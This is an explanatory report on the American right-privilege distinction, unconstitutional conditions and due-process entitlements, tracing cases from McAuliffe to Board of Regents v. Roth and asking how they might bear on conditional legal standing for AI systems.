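# The American Right-Privilege Distinction, Unconstitutional Conditions and Conditional Entitlements for AI

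## What is being judged, and the legal terms needed

The right-privilege distinction is an older doctrine of American constitutional law under which the Constitution protected what a person held by right, but not what the government gave as a favour, such as a public job or a welfare payment. The government could grant a favour on any terms and take it back at will. Between the 1920s and the 1980s the courts gave up most of this view, though parts of it survive. They replaced it with rules about which benefits a person can count on, what hearing the government must hold before ending one, and what it may not demand in exchange. These rules are also relevant to the newer idea of giving an AI system a legal standing that it would keep only while its conduct meets certain requirements.

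*Wyman v. James* (1971), a welfare case from New York, shows how a dispute over such a grant proceeds. Barbara James applied for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a programme that the states ran partly with federal money, shortly before her son Maurice was born in May 1967. A caseworker visited her apartment without objection from James, and the city approved the aid. Two years later, on 8 May 1969, a caseworker wrote that she would visit again on the 14th. James telephoned and offered to supply any information "reasonable and relevant" to her need, but not in her home. New York's rules required a visit at least every three months, and James still refused after the caseworker warned her that this would end the aid. The city notified her that it meant to stop the payments, held a hearing on 27 May at which she appeared with an attorney, ruled against her, and issued a notice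 of termination on 2 June. By her own account, she and her son had no other income. She sued, and a federal trial court held that she could turn the caseworker away and keep the aid. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, gave two reasons. First, the home visit was not a search, because nobody forced it on James. If she refused, the caseworker stayed out and the aid stopped. Second, even if the visit was a search, it was reasonable, because the caseworker gave notice, was not a police officer, and came to check that the child lived there and was benefiting from the money. Blackmun compared James to a taxpayer who may refuse to show an auditor proof of a deduction but then pays more tax. "The choice is entirely hers," he wrote. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought this only rephrased the problem, which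 for him was whether the government could use its largess (the legal scholar Charles Reich's word for everything of value that government hands out) to "buy up" constitutional rights.

Blackmun and Douglas also measured James's loss from different starting points. Blackmun said she ended up where she would have been if she had never applied, while Douglas said she would have had the money if she had not refused. Lawyers call this starting point the baseline, and much in later disputes over conditions depends on which baseline a court picks.

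Governments still attach conditions of this sort. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to document 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Axios' *Medicaid work rules revive fears of coverage losses in Arkansas* (2025) describes a Little Rock man who was then a graduate student working for Uber. He did not meet the reporting requirements and lost his coverage, and with it his antidepressants.

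### Three things a grantor can do

In this report, the grantor is the body that gives a benefit, and the holder is the person who receives it. A grantor can revoke the benefit, attach a burdensome condition to it, or repeal it, and a holder needs a different argument against each.

Revocation ends one holder's benefit, usually for breach of a condition. The natural complaint is that the grantor got the facts wrong or never listened, and the natural remedy is a hearing. James had a hearing, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the case raised no issue about its fairness. A better hearing would not have helped her, because a hearing mainly corrects mistakes, and she admitted refusing the visit and objected to the rule that required it.

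James objected to the condition. Every benefit comes with terms, and most only describe whom the benefit is for, as when AFDC required that the child actually live in the home. The difficulty starts when a term requires the holder to give up something she had before she applied, which in James's case was the right to keep officials without a warrant out of her home. A term is an unconstitutional condition if it makes a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right and the courts forbid it for that reason. William Van Alstyne's *The Demise of the Right-Privilege Distinction in Constitutional Law* (1968) shows that this kind of challenge is modest, because the holder concedes that she has no right to the benefit and relies only on the separate right that the condition would take from her. The doctrine therefore gives no help against a pointless or even outrageous term that touches no right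 named in the Constitution.

Repeal ends or changes the benefit for everyone. *Right–Privilege Distinction* (Mahoney and Karst, 1986) explains that after the courts turned away from the old doctrine, a state could still abolish a welfare programme outright, but it could not cut off an individual recipient without fair procedure. Congress abolished AFDC in 1996. If James had won her case, the ruling would have kept caseworkers out of her apartment, but it would not have protected the programme from repeal.

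A grantor can combine all three, as Arkansas did with Medicaid. The state changed the terms for a whole group of people, attached a monthly reporting duty, and then ended coverage one person at a time. Someone who lost coverage might challenge the new rule, how officials applied it to him, or both, and a court would consider each challenge separately.

### The clauses a holder can invoke

Two clauses of the Constitution guarantee "due process of law". The Fifth Amendment's clause applies only to the federal government, as the National Constitution Center explains. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment placed the same duty on the states, which may not "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" (Justia, *Fourteenth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*). The core of this guarantee is procedural due process, which requires the government to give notice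 and a fair chance to answer before it takes any of these away.

The Due Process Clause covers only the loss of life, liberty or property, so someone whose benefit has ended must first show that it counts as property. Courts treat a benefit as property if it is an entitlement, meaning that existing rules promise it to anyone who meets stated criteria and officials may not refuse or end it at their discretion. Chan Robles' *The Procedure Which Is Due Process*, a reprint of an annotated Constitution, describes this protection as procedural, not substantive. The holder can insist that a decision to end the benefit be properly made, but not that the benefit continue for ever. The clause also protects a "person", which becomes a difficulty when the holder is a machine.

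Courts have also drawn a rule called substantive due process from the same words. It forbids laws that are arbitrary or have no reasonable connection to a legitimate public purpose. Van Alstyne thought the old doctrine did the most harm here. It left people who depended on government jobs and benefits with no general protection against unreasonable rules, while people in private work kept some.

The First Amendment is a different sort of limit, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, the press, assembly and religion. It begins "Congress shall make no law", but the courts now apply it to the states as well. It does not oblige the government to supply anything, so nobody can use it to demand a public job, but an employee can invoke it if the government takes his job away because of what he said. The Fourth Amendment, on which James relied, works in the same way against unreasonable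 searches.

All these clauses restrain only government. Under what lawyers call the state action requirement, most constitutional limits apply only to conduct attributable to government. Despite the word "state", the requirement has the same scope for the national government as for the states, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022). The Thirteenth Amendment, which outlaws slavery, is an exception and also binds private people.

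It is usually easy to tell whether someone is acting for the state. An official who breaks state law still acts for the state if he is using the authority it gave him. A private body usually does not, even when it does work that sounds public. In a 2019 case that FindLaw reports, the private operator of Manhattan's public access television channels suspended two producers, who said it did so because of their film's content. The Supreme Court held that the operator was not a state actor, so the First Amendment did not limit its choice. *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), which Freedom Forum's *'Congress Shall Make No Law'* summarises, concerned a city manager who deleted comments from his Facebook page. The Court ruled that an official's act online is the government's only if he has actual authority to act for it and purports to be using that authority.

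Courts are also part of the government, which complicates private bargains. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the justices held that white homeowners did not violate the Constitution by voluntarily keeping an agreement not to sell to Black buyers, but that a state court could not enforce the agreement. The Constitution Annotated records that arguments about the reach of that ruling began at once and that later cases did not settle them. Still, these clauses ordinarily don't cover private promises. If a company promised its own AI system a standing, contract law or a statute would have to hold the company to it.

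### Privilege, power and immunity

In the right-privilege distinction, a "privilege" is a revocable favour. The Constitution uses the word differently. Its "privilege" of habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner make the government justify holding him, is as secure as any right in the document. Mahoney and Karst find no basis in the text for using the word to mean a revocable favour. Judges introduced that meaning later, above all Oliver Wendell Holmes in *McAuliffe v. Mayor of New Bedford* (1892), a case about a dismissed policeman.

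Legal theorists use "privilege" in another sense, which comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American who broke legal rights down into a few basic parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out his scheme, in which a person has a privilege to do something if she has no duty not to do it. Anyone who finds a shell on the beach has a privilege to pick it up. The definition doesn't specify who granted the liberty or whether anyone can withdraw it. A driving licence is a privilege in both senses, since it lifts the duty not to drive and the state can revoke it. Confusing the two senses leads people to conclude, mistakenly, that the government may take away whatever the law merely permits.

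Hohfeld's terms *power* and *immunity* describe revocability better. A grantor who can end a benefit has a power, which is an ability to change the holder's legal position. If the grantor lacks that ability, the holder has an immunity, such as the one civil servants have against dismissal when a new government comes in. Calling a benefit a revocable favour means the grantor kept the power to end it. Most of the law that replaced the old doctrine limits how the grantor may use that power, and much less of it takes the power away.

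### What counts as a precedent

When the Supreme Court rules on the federal Constitution, its decision and the reasoning needed to reach it bind every other American court. Courts don't have to follow passing remarks or dissents, including what Douglas wrote about buying up rights. The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, and any court can distinguish an earlier ruling, which means finding that the facts differ enough that the ruling doesn't apply.

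Both happened in the line of cases that includes *Wyman v. James*. In 1959 the justices had allowed the prosecution of a homeowner who would not admit a health officer tracing a rat infestation. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) they overruled that decision in part, and held that a city could not prosecute someone for turning away a housing inspector who had no warrant. *Camara* seemed to support James, and Douglas thought it decided the case. Blackmun distinguished it because the man in *Camara* faced a criminal charge, while James faced only the loss of her payments. He added that early-morning mass raids on the homes of welfare recipients, which some agencies had carried out, would be a different case.

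For AI systems, "precedent" can mean binding authority, a ruling that a court would have to follow if an AI system claimed a benefit. It can also mean a historical case to learn from, a record of how grantors used the power to revoke and which protections lasted. Only the historical sense is available at present. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with rights and duties of their own, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way.

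This could change, because courts extend old rulings by analogy. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects AI to receive some form of political recognition eventually and thinks a lawyer could already make a plausible argument for it, partly from cases on the rights of business corporations. Until a legislature or a court grants that recognition, the welfare and employment cases bind no one who makes a grant to an AI system. Even as history, those cases need some care, because James could bring an attorney to her hearing and then sue in her own name, and an AI system can do neither.

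The questions about a conditional grant come in this order:

1. Is there an entitlement, or may officials give and withhold the benefit as they choose?
2. If there is one, what hearing must the grantor hold before ending it?
3. Is the condition allowed at all, however good the hearing?
4. What can the grantor still repeal, even for holders who have kept every term?
5. Does any of this reach an AI system?

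A claimant can succeed on one question and still fail on the next. New York's rules promised aid to families that met the criteria, and James had her hearing before the payments were due to stop, but she lost her challenge to the condition. The question about AI comes last because courts have answered the others only for holders who were humans or their organisations.

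## The old test: right or privilege

Under the right-privilege distinction, courts could often decide a case without working through those questions one at a time. The judge identified what the claimant had lost, such as a job or a place at a university, and asked whether the Constitution gave anyone a right to it. It almost never did, so the benefit was a privilege, and the Constitution required neither a hearing nor a justification for its terms. If the claimant objected that the condition made him give up his freedom of speech or religion, the judge would answer that he could keep that freedom by doing without the benefit.

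### A policeman and a preacher

John McAuliffe was a policeman in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Rule 31 of the city's police regulations forbade officers to solicit money or other aid for any political purpose, and in 1891 the mayor removed him for breaking it. McAuliffe asked the state's highest court to order his reinstatement, arguing among other things that the rule invaded his right to express political opinions. In *McAuliffe v. Mayor of New Bedford* (1892), Holmes conceded that McAuliffe might have a right to talk politics, "but he has no constitutional right to be a policeman". Holmes wrote that most employees agree to give up some free speech when they take a job, and that McAuliffe could not complain because he had accepted the job on the terms offered.

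The rest of the opinion is more cautious. An 1890 state law let New Bedford's officers keep their posts "during good behavior" and required a hearing before removal, so Holmes checked that McAuliffe had received one. McAuliffe had attended, and there was evidence that he told the mayor, "I admit I am guilty; what's the penalty?" Holmes also wrote only that a city could impose "any reasonable condition" on its jobs. He thought Rule 31 was reasonable, though he doubted that a court could review the point.

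Later courts applied the sentence about the policeman much more broadly. Van Alstyne traced more than 70 cases that cited *McAuliffe*, and the person making the constitutional claim lost in 77 per cent of them. Those who lost included county employees in Los Angeles who would not sign a loyalty oath and a Utah high school student whose school barred him from extracurricular activities because he was married.

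Three years after *McAuliffe*, Holmes extended the idea from public jobs to public land. William F. Davis, a street preacher, had argued in an 1887 pamphlet that licensing open-air speech violated freedom of speech and religion, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Davis v. Massachusetts*. In 1894 he was in court again for preaching on Boston Common without a permit. The city's ordinance required a permit from the mayor to give a public address, fire a cannon, sell goods or put up a booth on public grounds, and it set no standards for granting one.

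In *Commonwealth v. Davis* (1895), Holmes upheld the conviction and wrote that Davis's argument contained the same kind of fallacy as McAuliffe's. He reasoned that the ordinance regulated the use of the Common, not speech in general. In his view, a legislature that forbade speaking in a public park no more infringed anyone's rights than a homeowner who forbade it in his house. Since the legislature could close the park to the public entirely, it could also take "the lesser step" of limiting what people did there.

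The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in 1897. Davis had objected that even if the city controlled the Common, the ordinance was arbitrary because everything depended on the mayor. Justice Edward White replied that this objection admitted the city's power and then denied it, since "the greater power contains the lesser". Lawyers call this the greater-includes-the-lesser argument, which holds that a government free to withhold a benefit altogether is free to grant it on any condition. But most state courts in the late nineteenth century struck down laws that let a mayor decide who could speak or parade on public grounds, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. In 1939 the Supreme Court began to protect speakers in streets and parks.

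### The university and the loyalty board

The University of California required able-bodied male students under 24 to take military science in their first two years. In 1933 two Methodist students, both sons of ministers, refused because their religion forbade training for war. They offered to take other courses instead, but the university suspended them. They could not afford a comparable education anywhere else in the state. Their lawyer argued that no state could make people give up a constitutional right to receive a privilege.

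In *Hamilton v. Regents of the University of California* (1934), Justice Pierce Butler of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Constitution protected the students' freedom to hold and teach their beliefs. But he took them to be claiming a right to attend a state university without taking one of its required courses, which he called untenable. "California has not drafted or called them to attend the university," he wrote. It made no difference that they couldn't afford another college. In a concurrence, Justice Benjamin Cardozo stressed that the requirement applied only to those who chose a university "maintained with the state's moneys".

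In *Hamilton*, Butler also reasoned that every state could train its able-bodied male citizens for military service, and he quoted an earlier ruling that conscientious objectors owed their exemption to Congress and not to the Constitution. On that reasoning, the students might have lost even if nobody had called their education a privilege, so the case is a less clear example of the old test than it looks.

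Dorothy Bailey's case depended much more on the distinction. She had worked for the federal government from 1939 until a staff reduction in 1947. In 1948 she returned as a training officer, on the condition that the Civil Service Commission could have her removed if an investigation within eighteen months found her disqualified. Two months later a loyalty board wrote that it had information linking her to the Communist Party. Bailey denied this on oath. She brought witnesses to one hearing and affidavits from some 70 people to another, and nobody testified against her. The evidence against her consisted of unsworn reports from informants, and the chairman of the review board said he had no idea who they were. The boards still found reasonable grounds to think her disloyal, had her removed, and barred her from federal employment for three years.

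The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. In *Bailey v. Richardson*, Prettyman (1950) accepted that Bailey had not had a trial "in any sense of the word" and asked whether she should have had one. He reasoned that a government job was not property or life, and he could not see how it was liberty, so the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause did not apply. Nor did the First Amendment help her, because it "does not guarantee Government employ". But he did strike down the three-year bar. The Supreme Court had held in 1946 that permanent exclusion from government service was a punishment, which requires a trial, and Prettyman thought a temporary exclusion differed only in degree.

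Judge Henry Edgerton, dissenting in *Bailey*, thought dismissal for disloyalty was a punishment too, because it ruined a person's reputation and prospects. He called Holmes's line about the policeman "greatly over-simplified". Even if a job was a privilege, he wrote, the government could not grant it on condition that the employee not hold certain ideas. The law professor Harry Kalven, reviewing a book on the loyalty programme, quoted the review board's chairman as saying that a dismissed employee was "ruined everywhere and forever". Kalven found it hard to avoid concluding that Edgerton was right.

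Bailey appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where the justices divided equally in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1951), with Justice Tom Clark taking no part. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in force but sets no precedent, so the Supreme Court never adopted Prettyman's reasoning.

### The premises behind the rulings

Reich (1964), in *The New Property*, found four premises in the case law on largess.

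- Right against privilege. If a licence was a right, its holder might get a hearing before the government revoked it. If it was a mere privilege, the government could revoke it without notice or hearing.
- The gratuity principle. A benefit is a gift, and the government is in much the same position as a private giver, who may give, withhold or take back as he likes. In 1941 a New York court applied this to a man on public assistance who insisted on sleeping under an old barn. By accepting charity, it held, he had consented to the rules that came with it.
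- The whole and its parts. This is the greater-includes-the-lesser argument from the *Davis* case.
- Internal management. A government running its own affairs should have the freedom of a private business. In 1940 the Supreme Court said that the government could choose its suppliers and set its terms as private buyers do. Tennessee's highest court had reasoned similarly in 1927 about John Scopes, the schoolteacher prosecuted for teaching evolution.

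Judges often failed to separate these descriptions, as Reich noted, but they don't all fit the same benefits. A welfare payment is easier to see as a gift than a policeman's wages are, because he earns them. "Internal management" describes running a police force better than it describes paying pensions.

The government's side had serious arguments, and the most common was that people had accepted the terms voluntarily. Nobody made McAuliffe join the police. Prettyman pointed out that Bailey took her job back knowing she still had to pass a loyalty investigation. If a court strikes out a term after the holder has accepted it, the grantor is left with a bargain it never offered and might have refused. But some people have little real choice. The California students could not pay for another college, and Reich observed that workers must pay taxes for social insurance with money they could otherwise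 have saved.

A separate argument concerns who should control public money and public work. Voters can hold a president or a legislature to account for what the government buys and whom it employs, but they can't do the same with federal judges. Prettyman wrote that courts could not take over judging whether executive employees were fit for their jobs without also taking responsibility for how the executive branch performed. He thought the pleas for fair play on Bailey's behalf were serious, but that they should be addressed to Congress and the President.

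Prettyman also compared public employees with private ones. A newspaper editor may write what he pleases, but the Constitution does not require a publisher who disagrees with him to print it. On this view, a public employee who loses his job over his politics has no better claim than a private employee in the same position.

By 1964 courts had already made exceptions to this. Reich found that they were most willing to protect whatever a person needed to earn a living, and generally required notice and a hearing before a state took away a professional licence. They gave the least protection to government contracts and subsidies. They also protected people whose benefits were revoked more than people whose applications were refused. Holders mostly gained procedural protections. If the government took back a television channel to make room for an educational station, it would still owe the licence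 holder no compensation, even if he had done nothing wrong.

### From public jobs to a private doctor's licence

Edward Barsky was a physician in private practice in New York, so public money and parity with private employers have little bearing on his case. In 1946 the House Committee on Un-American Activities demanded the records of a refugee organisation that he chaired. He refused on legal advice and served five months in jail for refusing. New York law allowed the state to discipline a doctor convicted of any crime anywhere, and the state began proceedings against his licence. Nobody alleged any failing in his work as a doctor, a fact noted in another opinion in the *Barsky* case.

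The state's reviewers disagreed about the penalty. Three doctors recommended a three-month suspension, but the full committee of ten voted six to four for six months. Another committee, of two lawyers and a doctor, recommended only a reprimand because the offence involved no moral turpitude. The Board of Regents, which had the final decision, suspended him for six months.

In *Barsky v. Board of Regents* (1954), Justice Harold Burton of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a doctor's suspension and called the practice of medicine "a privilege granted by the State". He also found the rule reasonable and the procedure fair, partly because a board of doctors could fit the penalty to the offence. He could probably have reached the same result without using the word "privilege".

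Douglas, dissenting in *Barsky*, was more worried about the consequences of calling work a privilege. By the reasoning of *McAuliffe*, he wrote, nobody has a constitutional right to teach, mine coal or work in a filling station, and so nobody has a right to work.

Van Alstyne explained how the distinction had expanded. Originally, the state could set whatever terms it liked only for advantages it handed out itself, and its rules for what people did with their own means had to be reasonable. Over several decades the Supreme Court accepted more and more regulation of private business and work, but it never held that these fell outside the Due Process Clause. In *Barsky* and a few similar cases, judges concluded that an activity was a privilege because the state could regulate it. The difference between a government job and a licence matters a great deal to the holder, because a dismissed policeman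 can look for other work, while a doctor who practises without a licence commits a crime.

### Why "no right" is not a reason

Van Alstyne thought the distinction was circular even when confined to public jobs and benefits, and he used Holmes's own writing to show this. In a 1918 article, Holmes argued that to say someone has a legal right is only to predict that the courts will act against anyone who violates it.

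Under that definition, the sentence about the policeman means that the courts will not help McAuliffe get his job back. That may be an accurate prediction, but it cannot also be the court's reason for refusing, because the court would then be reasoning that McAuliffe has no right because the courts will not protect him, and that they will not protect him because he has no right. Van Alstyne added that Holmes had not meant the sentence as a reason in this sense, but that later judges had used it as one.

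A defender of the old view could answer that "no right" is shorthand for the fact that the Constitution mentions speech but not police jobs. That answer isn't circular, but it moves the dispute to whether a job can count as "liberty" or "property" under the Due Process Clause, and a court then has to give reasons. Prettyman gave some in *Bailey*, including 160 years of practice in which no administrative employee had been entitled to a trial-like hearing before dismissal. The circularity argument doesn't refute such reasons, and shows only that the label "no right" can't replace them.

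Van Alstyne therefore answered the parity argument by pointing out that the Fourteenth Amendment has no exception for a state acting as an employer or landowner. A householder's freedom to silence his guests is thus no reason to let a city silence speakers in its park. He also thought that because private employers were free to treat people arbitrarily, it was more important that people could find fair treatment in public work.

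The government's size also mattered. When New Bedford dismissed McAuliffe, most of the country's jobs were still open to him. Reich counted more than nine million public employees in the early 1960s and estimated that, including defence workers, 15 to 20 per cent of the labour force got their main income from the government. Van Alstyne wrote that people on welfare had practically no alternative to accepting the government's terms.

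Van Alstyne's reply refutes the comparison with private employers, but it does not settle whether a job or a welfare payment is liberty or property.

### Five ways round the distinction

By 1968 courts had found several ways to help claimants without rejecting the distinction, and Van Alstyne counted five.

The claimant could argue that the term was an unconstitutional condition. The Supreme Court had accepted this argument for a trucking company in 1926 and, in 1963, for a worker who would not work on Saturdays. Van Alstyne thought the approach too blunt because, in its absolute form, it ignores the government's reasons for imposing the condition. For example, a city may have good reasons to question a policeman about his conduct on duty that it would not have for questioning the public.

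Courts could weigh a rule's indirect effects when it only discouraged people from using a right. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Supreme Court considered an Arkansas law that required public school teachers to list each year every organisation they had joined or regularly supported in the previous five years. The law did not punish membership of any group, but the teachers had no tenure and the lists were not confidential, so a teacher might well avoid controversial groups. The state had a legitimate interest in its teachers' outside commitments, but could have protected it in less intrusive ways. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Van Alstyne read the case to mean that a stronger public interest or the lack of an alternative could have saved the law, even if its effect on teachers had been the same.

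A claimant could also demand procedural due process. If the legislature had limited the grounds for ending a benefit, officials needed a fair procedure for deciding whether one of those grounds existed. This didn't help a person whom officials could remove without any reason. Van Alstyne gave the example of Mrs Thorpe, a public housing tenant whose agreement let the authority evict her on fifteen days' notice without explanation. The authority gave her notice shortly after she became chairman of a tenants' association. Without a hearing, she had little chance of proving that it was evicting her because of that role.

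Van Alstyne considered equal protection the most effective of the five. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and this applies to privileges as well as rights. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma loyalty oath that excluded people from public jobs for having joined certain organisations, even if they had not known what those organisations stood for. The justices said they did not need to decide whether anyone had a right to public employment, because the Constitution protects a public servant from an exclusion that is "patently arbitrary or discriminatory". Almost any unreasonable rule can be challenged on equal protection grounds, since it divides people into those who will comply and those who will not. The government can still avoid the challenge by ending the benefit for everyone, but Van Alstyne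 thought a state was unlikely to give up public schools or public employment to do so.

His other evidence for this route was a group of recent lower-court rulings against laws that made new residents wait a year for welfare. The Supreme Court agreed with those rulings in *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), and said that calling welfare a privilege did not answer the challenge. But the justices gave the waiting periods strict review because they penalised people for using their right to move between states. The decision is therefore narrower than his theory, and does not show that every unreasonable welfare rule would fail.

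The last route was the ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court used this ban to strike down a federal law that kept members of the Communist Party out of union office. The exclusion was a punishment whether holding union office was a right or a privilege. Few laws single people out in this way, so the route helps few claimants.

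Van Alstyne was dissatisfied with all five, because relying on any of them meant conceding that Holmes had been right about the job itself. He wanted courts to treat a person's interest in a public job, home or education as a right in itself, and to reject any rule not connected closely enough to an important public interest. The Supreme Court took a narrower approach in the 1970s. Drawing on Reich's work, it began to ask whether existing rules entitled the person to the benefit they were losing.

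## Does the holder have an entitlement?

Reich was a young law professor at Yale when he published *The New Property*. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, reports that Reich first thought about what it means to lose a government licence while he was a law clerk to Justice Hugo Black, because Edward Barsky's suspension distressed both men. Ten years later, Reich argued that people relied on doctors' licences, welfare payments and television channels as earlier generations had relied on land and savings, but that the law protected the newer holdings far less.

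### How largess becomes power

Reich sorted largess into eight forms: cash benefits, public jobs, licences to work, franchises, contracts, subsidies, services such as schooling, and the use of public resources such as grazing land and radio frequencies. Some of these never appear in a budget. A New York taxi owner paid the city $200 a year for a medallion, the permit to run a cab, but could sell it for more than $20,000 because the city had issued no new transferable medallions since 1937.

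To show the scale, he compared government spending at all levels in 1961, about $165 billion, with the country's personal income of about $416 billion. Nearly $58 billion of the spending went to social welfare. The comparison is rough, because much government spending never becomes anyone's income, and the spending figure leaves out the value of licences and franchises.

Much of the article explains how the government gains power over people's conduct by granting them things. A grant gives it a reason to supervise how the thing is used, and so to investigate holders, regulate them and punish misuse. Agencies then took a broad view of what was relevant. The District of Columbia refused a taxi permit to a man in his forties partly because of a sexual encounter in his car when he was in his twenties, though a court later ordered it to issue the permit. New York law took away the driving licence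 of anyone convicted under federal law of advocating the overthrow of the government.

Officials could also get results they had no authority to order. When New York's television channel 13 came up for sale, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, wanted it to go to an educational station. Congress had denied the FCC the power to choose between buyers. But the FCC could open a long and expensive investigation, and the seller feared one and sold to an educational group that had made the lowest bid.

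Reich described a pilot with twelve years' experience who contested a 60-day suspension for a minor violation. The Civil Aeronautics Board then investigated his whole career and revoked all his certificates for at least a year. Reich thought that holders facing such risks would rarely contest a decision and would avoid anything that might annoy an official. If he was right, court records understate the grantor's power, because the people who gave in never sued.

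He called this system a "new feudalism", and his main example was *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came to the United States in 1913, and from 1936 to 1955 he and his employers paid into Social Security, the federal old-age pension scheme. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation and provided that anyone deported on that ground would lose their pension. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his payments. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension five to four, reasoning that he had no "accrued property right" in the payments.

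A medieval vassal held his land on condition of loyalty and service, and could forfeit it to his lord if he failed in either. Reich thought Americans were coming to hold largess in much the same way, since the state could add to their obligations at will and take back the benefit for a breach. In Nestor's case, Congress added the condition after he had done what it penalised. The comparison is obviously weakened by the fact that a legislature, unlike a feudal lord, answers to voters. Reich replied that power can be just as oppressive to the individual when a majority stands behind it.

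### Reich's remedy and its critics

Reich based his remedy on the protection that private property gives an owner. On his own land, a person can do as he likes, within limits, and a government that wants to interfere has to justify itself. Elsewhere, he has to justify his own actions. Reich wanted government largess to give people similar protection because he thought civil liberties depended on it in practice, since few people will defy an official who controls their income.

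He argued that the government should have no power to "buy up" constitutional rights by attaching conditions to largess. Douglas later used the phrase "buy up" in Barbara James's case. He also wanted legislatures to attach only conditions relevant to the benefit's purpose, and to leave officials less discretion. He accepted that the Constitution required little of legislatures here, so these limits would have to be "largely self-imposed". An agency that refused or revoked a benefit should, in his view, give its reasons and hold a hearing, and a court should be able to review the result.

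For the benefits closest to a person's livelihood, he went further and argued that people should hold them as of right. A doctor could then expect to keep his licence, and a welfare recipient could expect to keep her payments. The state would deal with most violations through ordinary civil or criminal penalties and revoke the benefit only as a last resort. If it had to revoke a benefit through no fault of the holder, it should perhaps pay compensation. He thought such rights were most needed for unemployment pay, public assistance and old-age insurance.

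Reich argued that how much control the state should keep over a holding depends on the purpose it serves, not on its origin. He was answering the objection that largess is public money, so the public may do what it likes with it. He replied that land was once public largess too. American land titles go back to grants from a king or a government, often with conditions. The Homestead Act of 1862, for example, required settlers to live on the land and cultivate it. Nobody concludes from this that the government may still dictate what a landowner says or whom he associates with.

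A second fiscal objection is harder for Reich to answer. In Nestor's case the Court said that property rights in Social Security would deprive the program of the "flexibility and boldness" it needed as conditions changed. Reich replied that the justices had weighed nothing against that need. He argued that old people's security was itself a public interest, and that Congress had put it at risk for a policy he called "trivial and vindictive". This is a strong answer to Nestor's treatment, but it does not help a legislature that has to cut everyone's pension because money is running short, since a duty to compensate every holder would cancel the saving. Reich said only that compensation might "perhaps" be appropriate, and he left the design of the new institution to others.

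Libertarians shared Reich's worry about dependence but not his solution. When he died in 2019, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published an assessment of his work that compared him with the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman had proposed abolishing occupational licences in 1962 and favoured a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes through the tax system. The article argued that making it easier to sue over a revoked licence is very different from letting people work without one. On this view, Reich's remedies left government as large as before and gave lawyers more power.

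Reich had rejected any return to an earlier economic order because he thought it would only transfer power to "giant private governments", meaning large corporations. His objection may be a good reply to a general call for smaller government, but not really to Friedman's two proposals. Abolishing barbers' licences would not obviously strengthen any corporation. A payment set automatically by a person's income would leave officials little to decide, which is close to what Reich wanted.

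### What the Supreme Court took from him

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court brought part of Reich's argument into constitutional law. Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs.

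Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that welfare benefits were "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them", and that calling them a privilege did not answer the constitutional claim. In a footnote he added that it "may be realistic today" to regard them as more like property than a gratuity. He cited *The New Property* and quoted a 1965 article in which Reich observed that farmers, broadcasters and defence contractors already had secure entitlements from government, and that only the poor could not enforce theirs. Ending the payments therefore required due process, so the city had to hold a hearing first.

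The Court did not have to argue hard for this, because the city's lawyers did not dispute that due process applied to welfare, only what kind of review it required and when. The footnote is also tentative, and the word "statutory" in the main text limits the holding considerably, because it means the claim comes from the legislation that set the conditions for aid. Reich thought people should have a right to such benefits because they could not be independent without them. Brennan considered how desperate a family with no other income would be, but he used that to decide when the hearing had to take place.

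Resnik recounts that Black dissented in *Goldberg*, refusing to treat what he called a "promised charitable instalment" as a person's property. She notes the irony that he had also dissented in Barsky's case, where he called the right to practise medicine a very precious part of a doctor's liberty. A defender of Black could say that Barsky had trained for his profession and earned his own living in it, while a welfare recipient depends on other people's taxes. Reich, Black's former clerk, saw no such difference between a licence and a welfare payment.

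### The test: a claim founded on existing rules

*Goldberg* left it unclear what made an interest deserve protection. Brennan had mentioned both the statute and how grievous the loss would be, but a person may badly need a benefit that no rule promises him. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that protection depends on the rules rather than on the severity of the loss.

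David Roth's first teaching job was as an assistant professor of political science at a state university in Oshkosh, Wisconsin. His appointment ran from 1 September 1968 to 30 June 1969. Under state law, a teacher gained tenure after four years and could then keep the job "during efficiency and good behavior". The university only had to tell newer teachers by 1 February whether it would keep them on, and its rules stated that "no reason for non-retention need be given". It told Roth by the deadline that it would not rehire him, and gave no reason.

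Roth believed that the university was punishing him for criticising it. According to Douglas, who dissented, the faculty rated Roth an excellent teacher, and Roth had publicly attacked the administration for suspending 94 black students without determining whether each was guilty. His free speech claim had not yet gone to trial, so the justices had to decide only whether the university owed him reasons and a hearing.

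The trial court had weighed Roth's interest in being rehired against the university's interest in acting summarily, and found that Roth's was weightier. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for a five-to-three majority, replied that a court must first decide whether due process applies at all, which depends on whether the interest is by nature one of liberty or property. If due process applies, the weight of the interest helps the court decide what form the hearing should take.

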